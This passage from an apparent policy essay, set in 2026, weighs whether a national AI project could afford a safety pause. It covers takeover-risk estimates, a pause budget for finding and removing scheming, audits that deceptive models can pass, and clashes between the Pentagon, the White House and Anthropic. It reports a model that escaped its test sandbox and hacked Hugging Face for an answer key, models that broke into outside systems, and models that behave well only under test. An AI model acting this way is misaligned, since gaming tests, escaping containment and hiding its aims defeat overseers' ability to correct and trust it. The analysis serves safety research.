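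Greenblatt puts the risk of a takeover at about 20 percent under Plan C and 45 percent under Plan D. If he is right, a leader willing to spend a few months on safety could cut the risk by more than half. He thinks researchers assisted by powerful AIs could probably make progress by trial and error. They could test control measures by simulating attacks on them, create models that scheme and see which methods detect or remove the scheming, and use behavioral tests to improve everything else. He expects ruling out scheming to be the hardest part, since a scheming AI would try to pass the tests.

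Greenblatt's coauthors are more pessimistic about Plan C. Brendan Halstead puts the risk at about a third, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about half, and Larsen and Kokotajlo at roughly 70 percent. In the roadmap, which they describe as a very rough draft, Greenblatt and Larsen call a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of their plan. That fits Larsen's estimate much better than Greenblatt's.

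These numbers are all guesses, and they don't isolate the effect of time. Plan A lasts about six times as long as Plan D, but Lifland also gives it 5,000 times as many researcher-years of safety work and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety. Plan C lasts only about a month longer than Plan D, yet he thinks it raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. Most of that gain presumably comes from having a leader who takes the danger seriously. The third premise therefore depends partly on the fourth, because an extra month would help a project much less if its leaders had paused reluctantly.

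### A budget for an eight-month lead

A project with an eight-month lead couldn't safely pause for eight months. With a 5 percent chance of theft each month, it could expect to keep its lead for only 6.4 months. It should also allow for the chance that it has overestimated its lead, since estimates of the lead over the same Chinese model have differed by several months. Greenblatt and Larsen would also keep some of the lead in reserve so that the AIs in charge after the handoff could proceed carefully.

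| Item | Months |
|---|---|
| Measured lead | 8.0 |
| Expected loss to theft | −1.6 |
| Margin for an overestimated lead | −1.4 |
| Reserve for after the pause | −1.0 |
| Time left for the pause | 4.0 |
| Securing the model and setting up control measures | 0.5 |
| Looking for scheming and its causes | 1.5 |
| Retraining the model | 1.0 |
| Testing the new version, with outside reviewers | 1.0 |

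Apart from the theft calculation, these figures are only illustrations, but the order of the work would be hard to change. Researchers can't fix a fault before they find it, or test the new version before they have trained it. Extra staff might shorten the search, but the time needed for retraining would depend on the available chips. The budget also allows for only one attempt, so if the final tests showed that the new version was still deceptive, the project would need two or three months more than it had.

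Small changes in the assumptions greatly affect the length of the pause. With a six-month lead, a fair guess for 2026, the same deductions would leave 2.6 months, and with a four-month lead they would leave about one. Doubling the monthly risk of theft would shorten the pause in the eight-month case from 4.0 months to 2.7. Even at 5 percent a month, thieves would have nearly a one in five chance of succeeding during a four-month pause.

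A four-month pause would favor research that gives results quickly. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside AI models, has turned to work it can test on current ones, as he explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. The company says its methods make unsafe behavior and dishonest reasoning easier to detect, so a project could use similar methods to look for scheming.

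Greenblatt expects AI to speed up safety research about threefold on average while the general speedup rises from 3 to 15. Four months at that average would equal about 12 months of work at the old pace. Four months at the end of that period, when the safety speedup is 5.1, would equal about 20. A project that timed its pause well might therefore do well over a year of research, though some of the work would have to wait for training runs or for people to understand the results.

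### Whether months are too few

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high both under a US national project and if private companies keep competing with little regulation. They give both the same rating even though they list the ability to impose safeguards centrally as an advantage of a national project. They rate the risk as low only under an international halt, and they think it might take decades of research to know that going ahead was safe. If they are right, pausing for eight months instead of four would make little difference. However, they define the national project as one in which the government races, so their rating partly reflects the racing and doesn't show that a project that stopped to do safety work would be equally dangerous.

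Kokotajlo gave more specific reasons in a July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, mentioned an OpenAI model that had used unknown software flaws to escape its test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. She asked why developers couldn't just keep learning from such failures. He answered that some failures stay hidden until it is too late, because a smart, misaligned AI might conceal its aims for as long as it had to.

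He also expects developers to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart training with a different architecture. The four-month budget allows one retraining but not a new architecture. Making an AI safe might also require longer training. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers working alone could solve alignment in a decade. He thinks a few years might be enough if they had a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people.

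The disagreement is partly about what the pause has to achieve. If researchers had to make superintelligence safe before the pause ended, a few months would almost certainly be too little. Greenblatt and Larsen want the pause to produce AI researchers that people can trust to do the rest, which is more realistic in that time. But those AIs would face the same foreign rivals, and in this budget they would have a lead of only one month.

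### Whether alignment needs a pause

Other researchers think ordinary development might be enough. Anthropic's alignment blog describes a way to align a model without first solving alignment in general. The developer audits the model several times during training, using many methods at once. If the audits find signs of misalignment, researchers look for the cause, rewind the last stage of training and try again. A company could do this between product releases. An older post, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, argues that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if safety efforts hardly grow. Greenblatt's estimate for Plan D implies a 55 percent chance of avoiding takeover with almost no slowdown.

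A very long stop could also hold safety research back. AI 2040 expresses some sympathy for an indefinite halt but points out that alignment researchers would have less to work with while capabilities stood still. It predicts that such a halt would eventually collapse and the race would resume with less safety work done than under its own plan.

These arguments make a pause less urgent, but a 45 percent risk of takeover is still enormous. Auditing and retraining can only fix the faults that auditors find. Extra months help most if alignment is moderately hard. If it is easy, developers will manage without them, and if it takes decades, a few months won't be enough.

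### Recognizing a dangerous approach

A project that used its time well might discover that its whole approach was too dangerous to continue. Barnett and Scher list questions that still need research, including how the project could recognize this. They want a safety plan that ends with the project either building an aligned AI or safely discovering that it can't.

Anthropic proposes treating repeated, consistent failures to align a model as a signal that the developer should change its plans and explain as well as it can why alignment looks intractable. This works only if the developer notices the failures. Greenblatt and Larsen accept that their methods could also fail while appearing to work, and then nobody would know that the plan needed changing.

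More testing doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose researchers think there is a 30 percent chance that their model is scheming. They have an audit that catches 60 percent of scheming models and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is scheming falls to

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.16

or 16 percent. If it also passes a second audit that is just as good and completely independent, the chance falls to about 8 percent. But if every scheming model that fools the first audit also fools the second, the second result provides no reassurance at all. The project could spend months repeating similar tests and become more confident without good reason.

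Models that can tell a test from real use make the problem worse, because they may behave well only during tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have already studied this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Nanda says their work influenced his team's change of direction. A reliable way to read a model's internal activity would help a great deal, because researchers would no longer have to depend on the model's behavior.

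Catching a model scheming would be much clearer evidence. Greenblatt and Larsen would then tell the public, reconsider whether to keep using the model, and keep records good enough to convince rival companies and governments that the incident was real. They are unsure whether to train the scheming out of the model, because that might only teach it to hide better. They also think a government might remain unconvinced after several such discoveries, and they say developers should be ready in that case to keep working with models that are probably scheming.

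Outsiders might notice problems the project had missed. AI 2040 calls for developers to publish almost all their research, partly so that others can raise the alarm. The hoped-for result, according to the subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, is that "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that." A secret national project would lose this outside scrutiny. It would also have no independent American competitor to expose its errors, as Los Alamos exposed errors in Livermore's x-ray laser work.

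The project would also need an alternative plan if it decided to stop. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticizes a Google safety plan that depends on eight conditions and fails if any one is false. Even if each condition were independent and 90 percent likely, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43 percent. The post recommends having alternatives ready for when a condition fails.

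Greenblatt and Larsen suggest some alternatives, but a national project would find most of them hard to accept. It could let its rivals overtake it, put all its resources into safety and share the results with those rivals. Greenblatt and Larsen think company chief executives would refuse, and a government that had merged its laboratories to stay ahead of China would probably refuse too. The project could instead use its lead to gain a military advantage, with AIs it could still control, and so buy more time. It could also have its AIs design better ways to verify an international agreement, but China would still have to accept the agreement. Officials who disliked all these choices would have a strong reason to treat ambiguous test results as good news.

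## Pressure from defense and intelligence agencies to use the capability

Some of those officials would run agencies that already had uses for the model. The fourth premise is that those in command would choose to slow down, and defense and intelligence agencies would be among the first to tell them what would be lost by doing so. The United States had no national project in 2026, but these agencies dealt with frontier models all year, and two lawsuits made some of those dealings public.

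### Why an agency would rather use a model than wait

An agency benefits from a capable model as soon as its staff can use it. In September David Imbordino, who heads cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI could help analysts sort far more of the data the agency collects. Tasks that take days or weeks would go "much faster", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Within a month, a manager could count the hours saved. A month of alignment research might slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody could measure the reduction, and everyone else would share the benefit.

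A pause would leave agencies with the model they already had, so how much it hurt them would depend on what they used the model for. Analysts who sort intercepted messages need a good model, whether or not China has one too. Hackers who break into foreign networks also need a lead over the people defending them. If a project with a six-month lead paused for four months, the analysts would get their next model four months late, while the hackers' lead would shrink from six months to two, giving the hackers more reason to object.

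The agencies' advantage would also decay if they didn't use it. An unknown flaw in foreign software is valuable only until someone else finds and fixes it, and defenders with better models will find it sooner. Anthropic gave early versions of its Mythos model to roughly 150 organizations, many of which used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Every repair to widely used software closes a flaw the NSA might have exploited. If the project paused training, it would find fewer new flaws to replace the lost ones than if it had continued, and its rivals would catch up in the meantime.

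Planners also tend to assume the worst about rivals, because underestimating a rival usually hurts them more than overestimating it. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance that China is secretly about to match the American model, and think that being unprepared would be ten times as bad as hurrying unnecessarily. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and hurrying has one of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. They would hurry at any probability above 1/11, or about 9 percent. This calculation leaves out the chance that hurrying itself causes a disaster, the risk that safety researchers worry about and planners are least equipped to estimate.

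Secrecy makes such errors harder to catch. In June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An American official then told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood an authorized exercise to test internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Warner has far more access to secrets than any outside researcher, yet the public can't tell whether he got an important fact wrong or the official was playing it down.

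AI model testing also moved toward the intelligence agencies. CAISI, the civilian testing center, publishes many of its results. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cites a June Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in the center as national security concerns grew. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that by August the NSA had a key role in a new voluntary testing program, and that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

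### The Pentagon's AI strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told them to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

Hegseth did not define alignment. AI researchers would take it in the technical sense, as a property of AI systems. In government memos, it often means that offices and policies agree, and Hegseth used the verb that way twice in the same document, when he called the effort "aligned with America's AI Action Plan" and when he ordered that existing guidance be brought into line with his directives. The sentences around the disputed phrase are about learning speed and adoption rates, so he may have meant that officials shouldn't wait for every office to agree. The Decoder's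 *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes the technical reading. It describes a later naval strategy that repeats the trade-off, and applies it to the systems the Navy wants to run on its warships.

If Hegseth meant it in the technical sense, he had decided the central trade-off of the fourth premise in favor of speed. The rest of the memo favors speed either way. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible barriers to progress, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not written into law.

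Hegseth's measures would also affect managers' priorities. Managers had to report each month on how fast they deployed AI, and future funding would depend largely on usage and "mission impact". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI surge is a reckless, unviable defense strategy* objects that this measures adoption instead of reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, since an unreliable system should have less mission impact. But the only benchmark Hegseth ordered for the models themselves was for "objectivity", by which he mainly meant freedom from ideological tuning. A manager who delayed a model after finding signs of deception would look worse on deployment speed and get no credit for the discovery.

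Three days later, in a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth said barriers to testing and contracting were now "operational risks", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He defined responsible AI as truthful systems that the military uses securely and lawfully. The law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that his terms could conflict with the safety guardrails common in commercial AI.

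The previous administration also wanted new capabilities. When Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a national security strategy for AI in October 2024, he said that the country "must once again develop new capabilities" (Sullivan, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). Unlike Hegseth's memo, he put equal emphasis on managing the risks. A national project would probably outlast several administrations and could face both attitudes toward risk.

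The strategy is weaker evidence about a pause than its language suggests, because it covers how quickly the military adopts models that companies have already released. An official could accept an imperfect model for staff work and still oppose training a superintelligence that nobody knew how to control.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In his strategy, Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic was already resisting that demand. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

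American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all remaining restrictions. The company dropped most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and he objected to mass surveillance because AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing laws had not anticipated. The Pentagon could already collect Americans' social media posts and concealed carry permits, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), so a promise to obey the law might not rule out much surveillance.

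The Pentagon also had a reasonable objection. A senior official said that so many cases fell into a gray area that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking an application (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defense, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat would have treated Anthropic as a danger to national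 security, while the second would have treated it as essential.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to switch, and in mid-March the military was still using Anthropic's products in its operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified it, told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that "we are very close here".

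Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law that covers sabotage by an "adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which is broader |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation while the case continued | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
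| Main ruling | August 27: struck the designation down | September 25: upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |
| Next step | The government appealed the March ruling | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

Anthropic (2026) noted the March injunction and the government's appeal in its brief to the Washington court. In August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it. Officials had backed away from their claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026) replied in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

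The Washington court found that uncertainty sufficient. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even with "noble intentions" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). He warned that an overly constrained model might shut down and make a military operation fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of restrictions. She expected Anthropic's replacement to face the same choice between giving in and being named a national security threat.

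In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials, including Sullivan, supported the petition and called the Pentagon's reasons "pretextual" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thought the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

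Claude's developer had told the Pentagon, after months of testing and explanation, that the model wasn't ready for a particular job. Hegseth could have tested that claim or bought another model. Instead, on Lin's reading of the evidence, he tried to make an example of the company. His insistence on all lawful uses doesn't prove that he planned to use Claude for either of the disputed ones, and the dispute wasn't about the pace of AI development. But the same officials would like it even less if a project director told them that a model should be delayed for safety.

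### The NSA and Mythos

In April, the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model then restricted to about 40 organizations, to look for software vulnerabilities (Kanchwala, *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, 2026). The NSA wanted the best available model enough to get it from a company that the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, called a national security risk.

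In June the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations" and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the sources expected the model to be useful for getting into Chinese or Iranian networks, but they didn't know whether the engineers were helping with active operations or only adapting the model. Small Wars Journal's summary of the *Financial Times* report (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed whether Mythos was active in offensive missions. The evidence for defensive use is somewhat better, since it includes the official's account of the test that Warner had described.

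Officials reportedly planned for the worst case, assuming that America's adversaries would use similar models for hacking, and concluded that the NSA needed to gain an early advantage. The heads of the cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes alliance (the United States and four English-speaking allies) made a more defensive version of the argument that month, writing in a statement published by the NSA (2026) that "we must act swiftly to remain ahead".

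Parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June, when the White House restricted its export. By August, the agency's deputy director was saying the NSA wanted access to all AI models. Members of both parties could support that. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had said in May that it would be "insane" for spy agencies to lack early access to models that could help with hacking and defense (Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026).

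Giving the NSA early access to new models has safety benefits, because it knows more about hacking than most civilian testers and can warn others about what a model can do. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks. If its testers found that a new model could penetrate almost any system, the agency would have a reason to start using the model as well as a reason to hold it back.

### Caution inside and above the agencies

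Military commanders have good reasons to want reliable AI. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, argues that the Pentagon needs systems that stay within their intended use and don't behave erratically in the field. The military spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top secret clearance, and it tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Replacing Claude also took time. Scientific American reported that any substitute had to pass strict security reviews before entering a classified system. In September, about six months after the designation, Michael said roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

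Michael warned in his memo that the Pentagon would be operating a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and change its behavior in the middle of a war, a fear alignment researchers would recognize. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas and another judge also worried at the May hearing in Washington that the model was unpredictable. Officials who had this fear about AI in general would have a strong reason to fund alignment research and wait for results. But the Pentagon applied it to one supplier and moved the work to models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, whose inner workings are also largely opaque.

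People outside the Pentagon sometimes restrained it, as the White House did with its export limits and Lin did with her rulings. A new AI contract in May also left out the phrase "any lawful use" and was to bar use of the model on Americans' data. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the White House wanted the contract to serve as a template for other companies. The Pentagon also compromised by accepting safety clauses that OpenAI added to its deal after a public backlash.

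Courts would be much less useful for protecting a pause. Judge Lin stopped the government from punishing a critic, but she did not tell the Pentagon how to use AI. In April the Washington court was reluctant even to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. Either court would be unlikely to stop a president who ordered a national project to resume training.

The most important counterevidence is that no agency in these disputes publicly pressed a developer to start a training run early or skip its safety tests. Agencies mostly wanted wider use of existing models and quick access to new ones, and a project could give them both while it paused. Conflict with the agencies would come later in the pause. Hegseth's 30-day rule assumes a steady supply of better models, and Katsas wrote that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". During a full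 stop, the project's best model would not improve, perhaps for months, while the agencies read reports of Chinese progress.

### If the government owned the laboratory

Much of the Anthropic dispute couldn't happen inside a national project, because the government would have no contract to renegotiate and no supplier to blacklist. If the director refused to release a model for some use, the president could order the release or replace the director. The director would also have less legal protection than Anthropic did. The First Amendment limited how the government could punish a private company for criticizing it, but the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

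The public would also learn less. Anthropic saw the papers behind its designation only after it sued, and the lawsuit revealed Michael's memo and his email about being very close to a deal. Without those two documents, Hegseth's account of Anthropic as a dangerous supplier would have been much harder to check. In a secret project, a memo overruling the safety team would probably stay classified for decades.

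Ownership would also take away the Pentagon's alternatives. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because, as he told Amodei, he had "many other vendors to choose from". Michael said afterward that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and Hegseth's January strategy had praised competition over central planning, so a merger would conflict with the Pentagon's own policy on this point. If one project owned every leading laboratory, the agencies couldn't go elsewhere when it paused. They would have to wait or get the pause overruled, and every agency that wanted a better model would press the same director. The director would have more bargaining power than Anthropic had, but only with the president's support.

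There is a good argument that government ownership would make officials listen more carefully to the project's scientists. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Trump called it a radical left company. Much of their anger was about private executives setting terms for an elected government. They couldn't make that complaint about the government's own scientists, who would have security clearances and no shares to protect. Those scientists could also show officials evidence that a company might keep to itself. But presidents don't always follow such advice. Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb after his government's scientific advisers recommended against it.

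How strongly defense pressure affected the project would depend a good deal on which department ran it. Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* worried that relying on private firms might do too little to meet specific defense needs. A Pentagon laboratory would solve that problem by putting those needs first, but its director would report to the secretary of defense, whose forces would be waiting for the next model. If a civilian department ran the project, the Pentagon would be a powerful customer, but the director could refuse its requests for as long as the president agreed.

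## What the White House did with its power over frontier models in 2026

President Trump could restrain the laboratories without owning them. In June 2026 his administration asked developers for early access to new models and barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. In September the laboratories themselves called for a slower pace, and Trump had to decide whether to give up some speed for safety. That decision came closer to testing the fourth premise than anything else that year.

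### Early access to new models

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on May 21 but called it off, saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). He signed a similar order on June 2 (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). Earlier drafts had given the government 90 days of early access, but the final version gave it 30 (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

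The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using these provisions to require a license for developing or releasing a model.

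The stated reason was cybersecurity. Trump told agencies to strengthen government networks' defenses, help hospitals, banks and utilities get AI tools for defense, and set up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws. Thirty days would give defenders time to make some repairs before attackers could use the model. That is a safety benefit, but it has little to do with alignment, since a deceptive model that was bad at hacking wouldn't count as a covered frontier model.

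Government testing could delay a release by a month at most, and by less if the developer had planned to spend that month on its own tests. It wouldn't slow development, because the developer could train its next model in the meantime.

### The directive to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to limit access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to US nationals. The company had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, earlier that week. Albergotti (2026) reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the directive also applied to Anthropic's employees, many of whom are foreign.

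According to Anthropic, the government said it had found a jailbreak, a way for users to get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the flaw wasn't serious enough to justify such a drastic step. The White House did not immediately answer Albergotti's questions, so his account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, the company it was restricting.

Albergotti pointed out that users have found jailbreaks for every AI model. He thought that if the government applied the same rule to every developer, frontier models would become unprofitable and perhaps illegal to develop, because so many foreigners work on them. He also said the White House might be punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. He thought Anthropic was partly responsible, since it had lobbied harder than anyone for the government to take AI's dangers seriously.

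The government restricted access by nationality, which makes more sense as protection against espionage than as a response to a jailbreak. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, while a Canadian researcher at Anthropic would lose access to a model she was helping to make safe. There were also suspicions in 2026 that China had gained access to Mythos 5.

About two weeks later, the government partly restored access to the two models. OpenAI then limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government restrict access to a competitor's models.

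### What the laboratories proposed in September

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On September 12 Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He was worried partly because AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, over nine hours that Saturday, the four biggest American laboratories all endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant less growth.

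Their firmest commitment was to give independent evaluators access. Anthropic promised them "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Evaluators with that much access might notice dangers that a company had missed or ignored, but admitting them doesn't require the company to slow down.

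The slower pace depended on others' cooperation. Amodei hoped the leading laboratories would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from the United States and other democratic governments. He wanted the US government to waive antitrust restrictions that could prevent such an agreement. Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He also said that progress would still be rapid with pacing, but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and careful safety arguments take time and money.

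Amodei also described several possible agreements with rival governments, from easiest to hardest. Countries could ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They could set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop better versions of themselves. The hardest agreement would limit the overall pace of AI development, or even pause it. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent, and argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

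This is plausible if both countries obey the limit. If the Americans alone did, six months at half speed could halve a six-month lead.

Several experts were doubtful. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful American laboratories would set the rules for everyone, protected by an antitrust waiver. His objection applies more strongly to a merger, which would put a single organization in charge. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said the companies would control the audits until they made their commitments specific and public.

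There was also reason to doubt how much the companies would sacrifice. Each could have slowed its own work at any time without Trump's permission. OpenAI did put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic and OpenAI later released stronger models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases don't contradict what Altman had said about pacing, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether either company slowed down.

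### How Trump answered

Trump rejected an AI slowdown within two days. At his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explained that Trump saw AI mainly as a competition with China and wanted minimal regulation, and that his allies considered the companies' warnings overblown or self-serving.

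It was reasonable to suspect the companies of self-interest, because an antitrust waiver and a common speed limit might have protected the leading laboratories from newer competitors. But Trump could have told government scientists to check the companies' claims before he answered, and he gave them almost no time to do so.

The president did not forbid the companies from slowing down. Anthropic could still admit its evaluators, and any laboratory could postpone a training run if it was willing to fall behind its competitors. In a national project, the same answer from the president would have bound every leading American laboratory at once.

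### The accord of September 29

On September 29 Trump gathered the companies' leaders at the White House to sign a voluntary accord on safety. The signers were Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

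1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its potential for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical harm.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor who checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

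This goes further than the June order in an important way, because companies are supposed to monitor alignment, including while a model is still in training, and to make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

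None of the four layers limits the pace of AI development, and the accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu notes that on the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously, but only if someone had passed them on to it.

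The signers could agree on the accord partly because it left the question of pace open. It also mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

That day Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), whose reported contents are more modest than its title. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. Because the new term covers all AI, an official who wanted to warn the president about superintelligence in the researchers' sense would need another word for it.

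### The Super Intelligence Force

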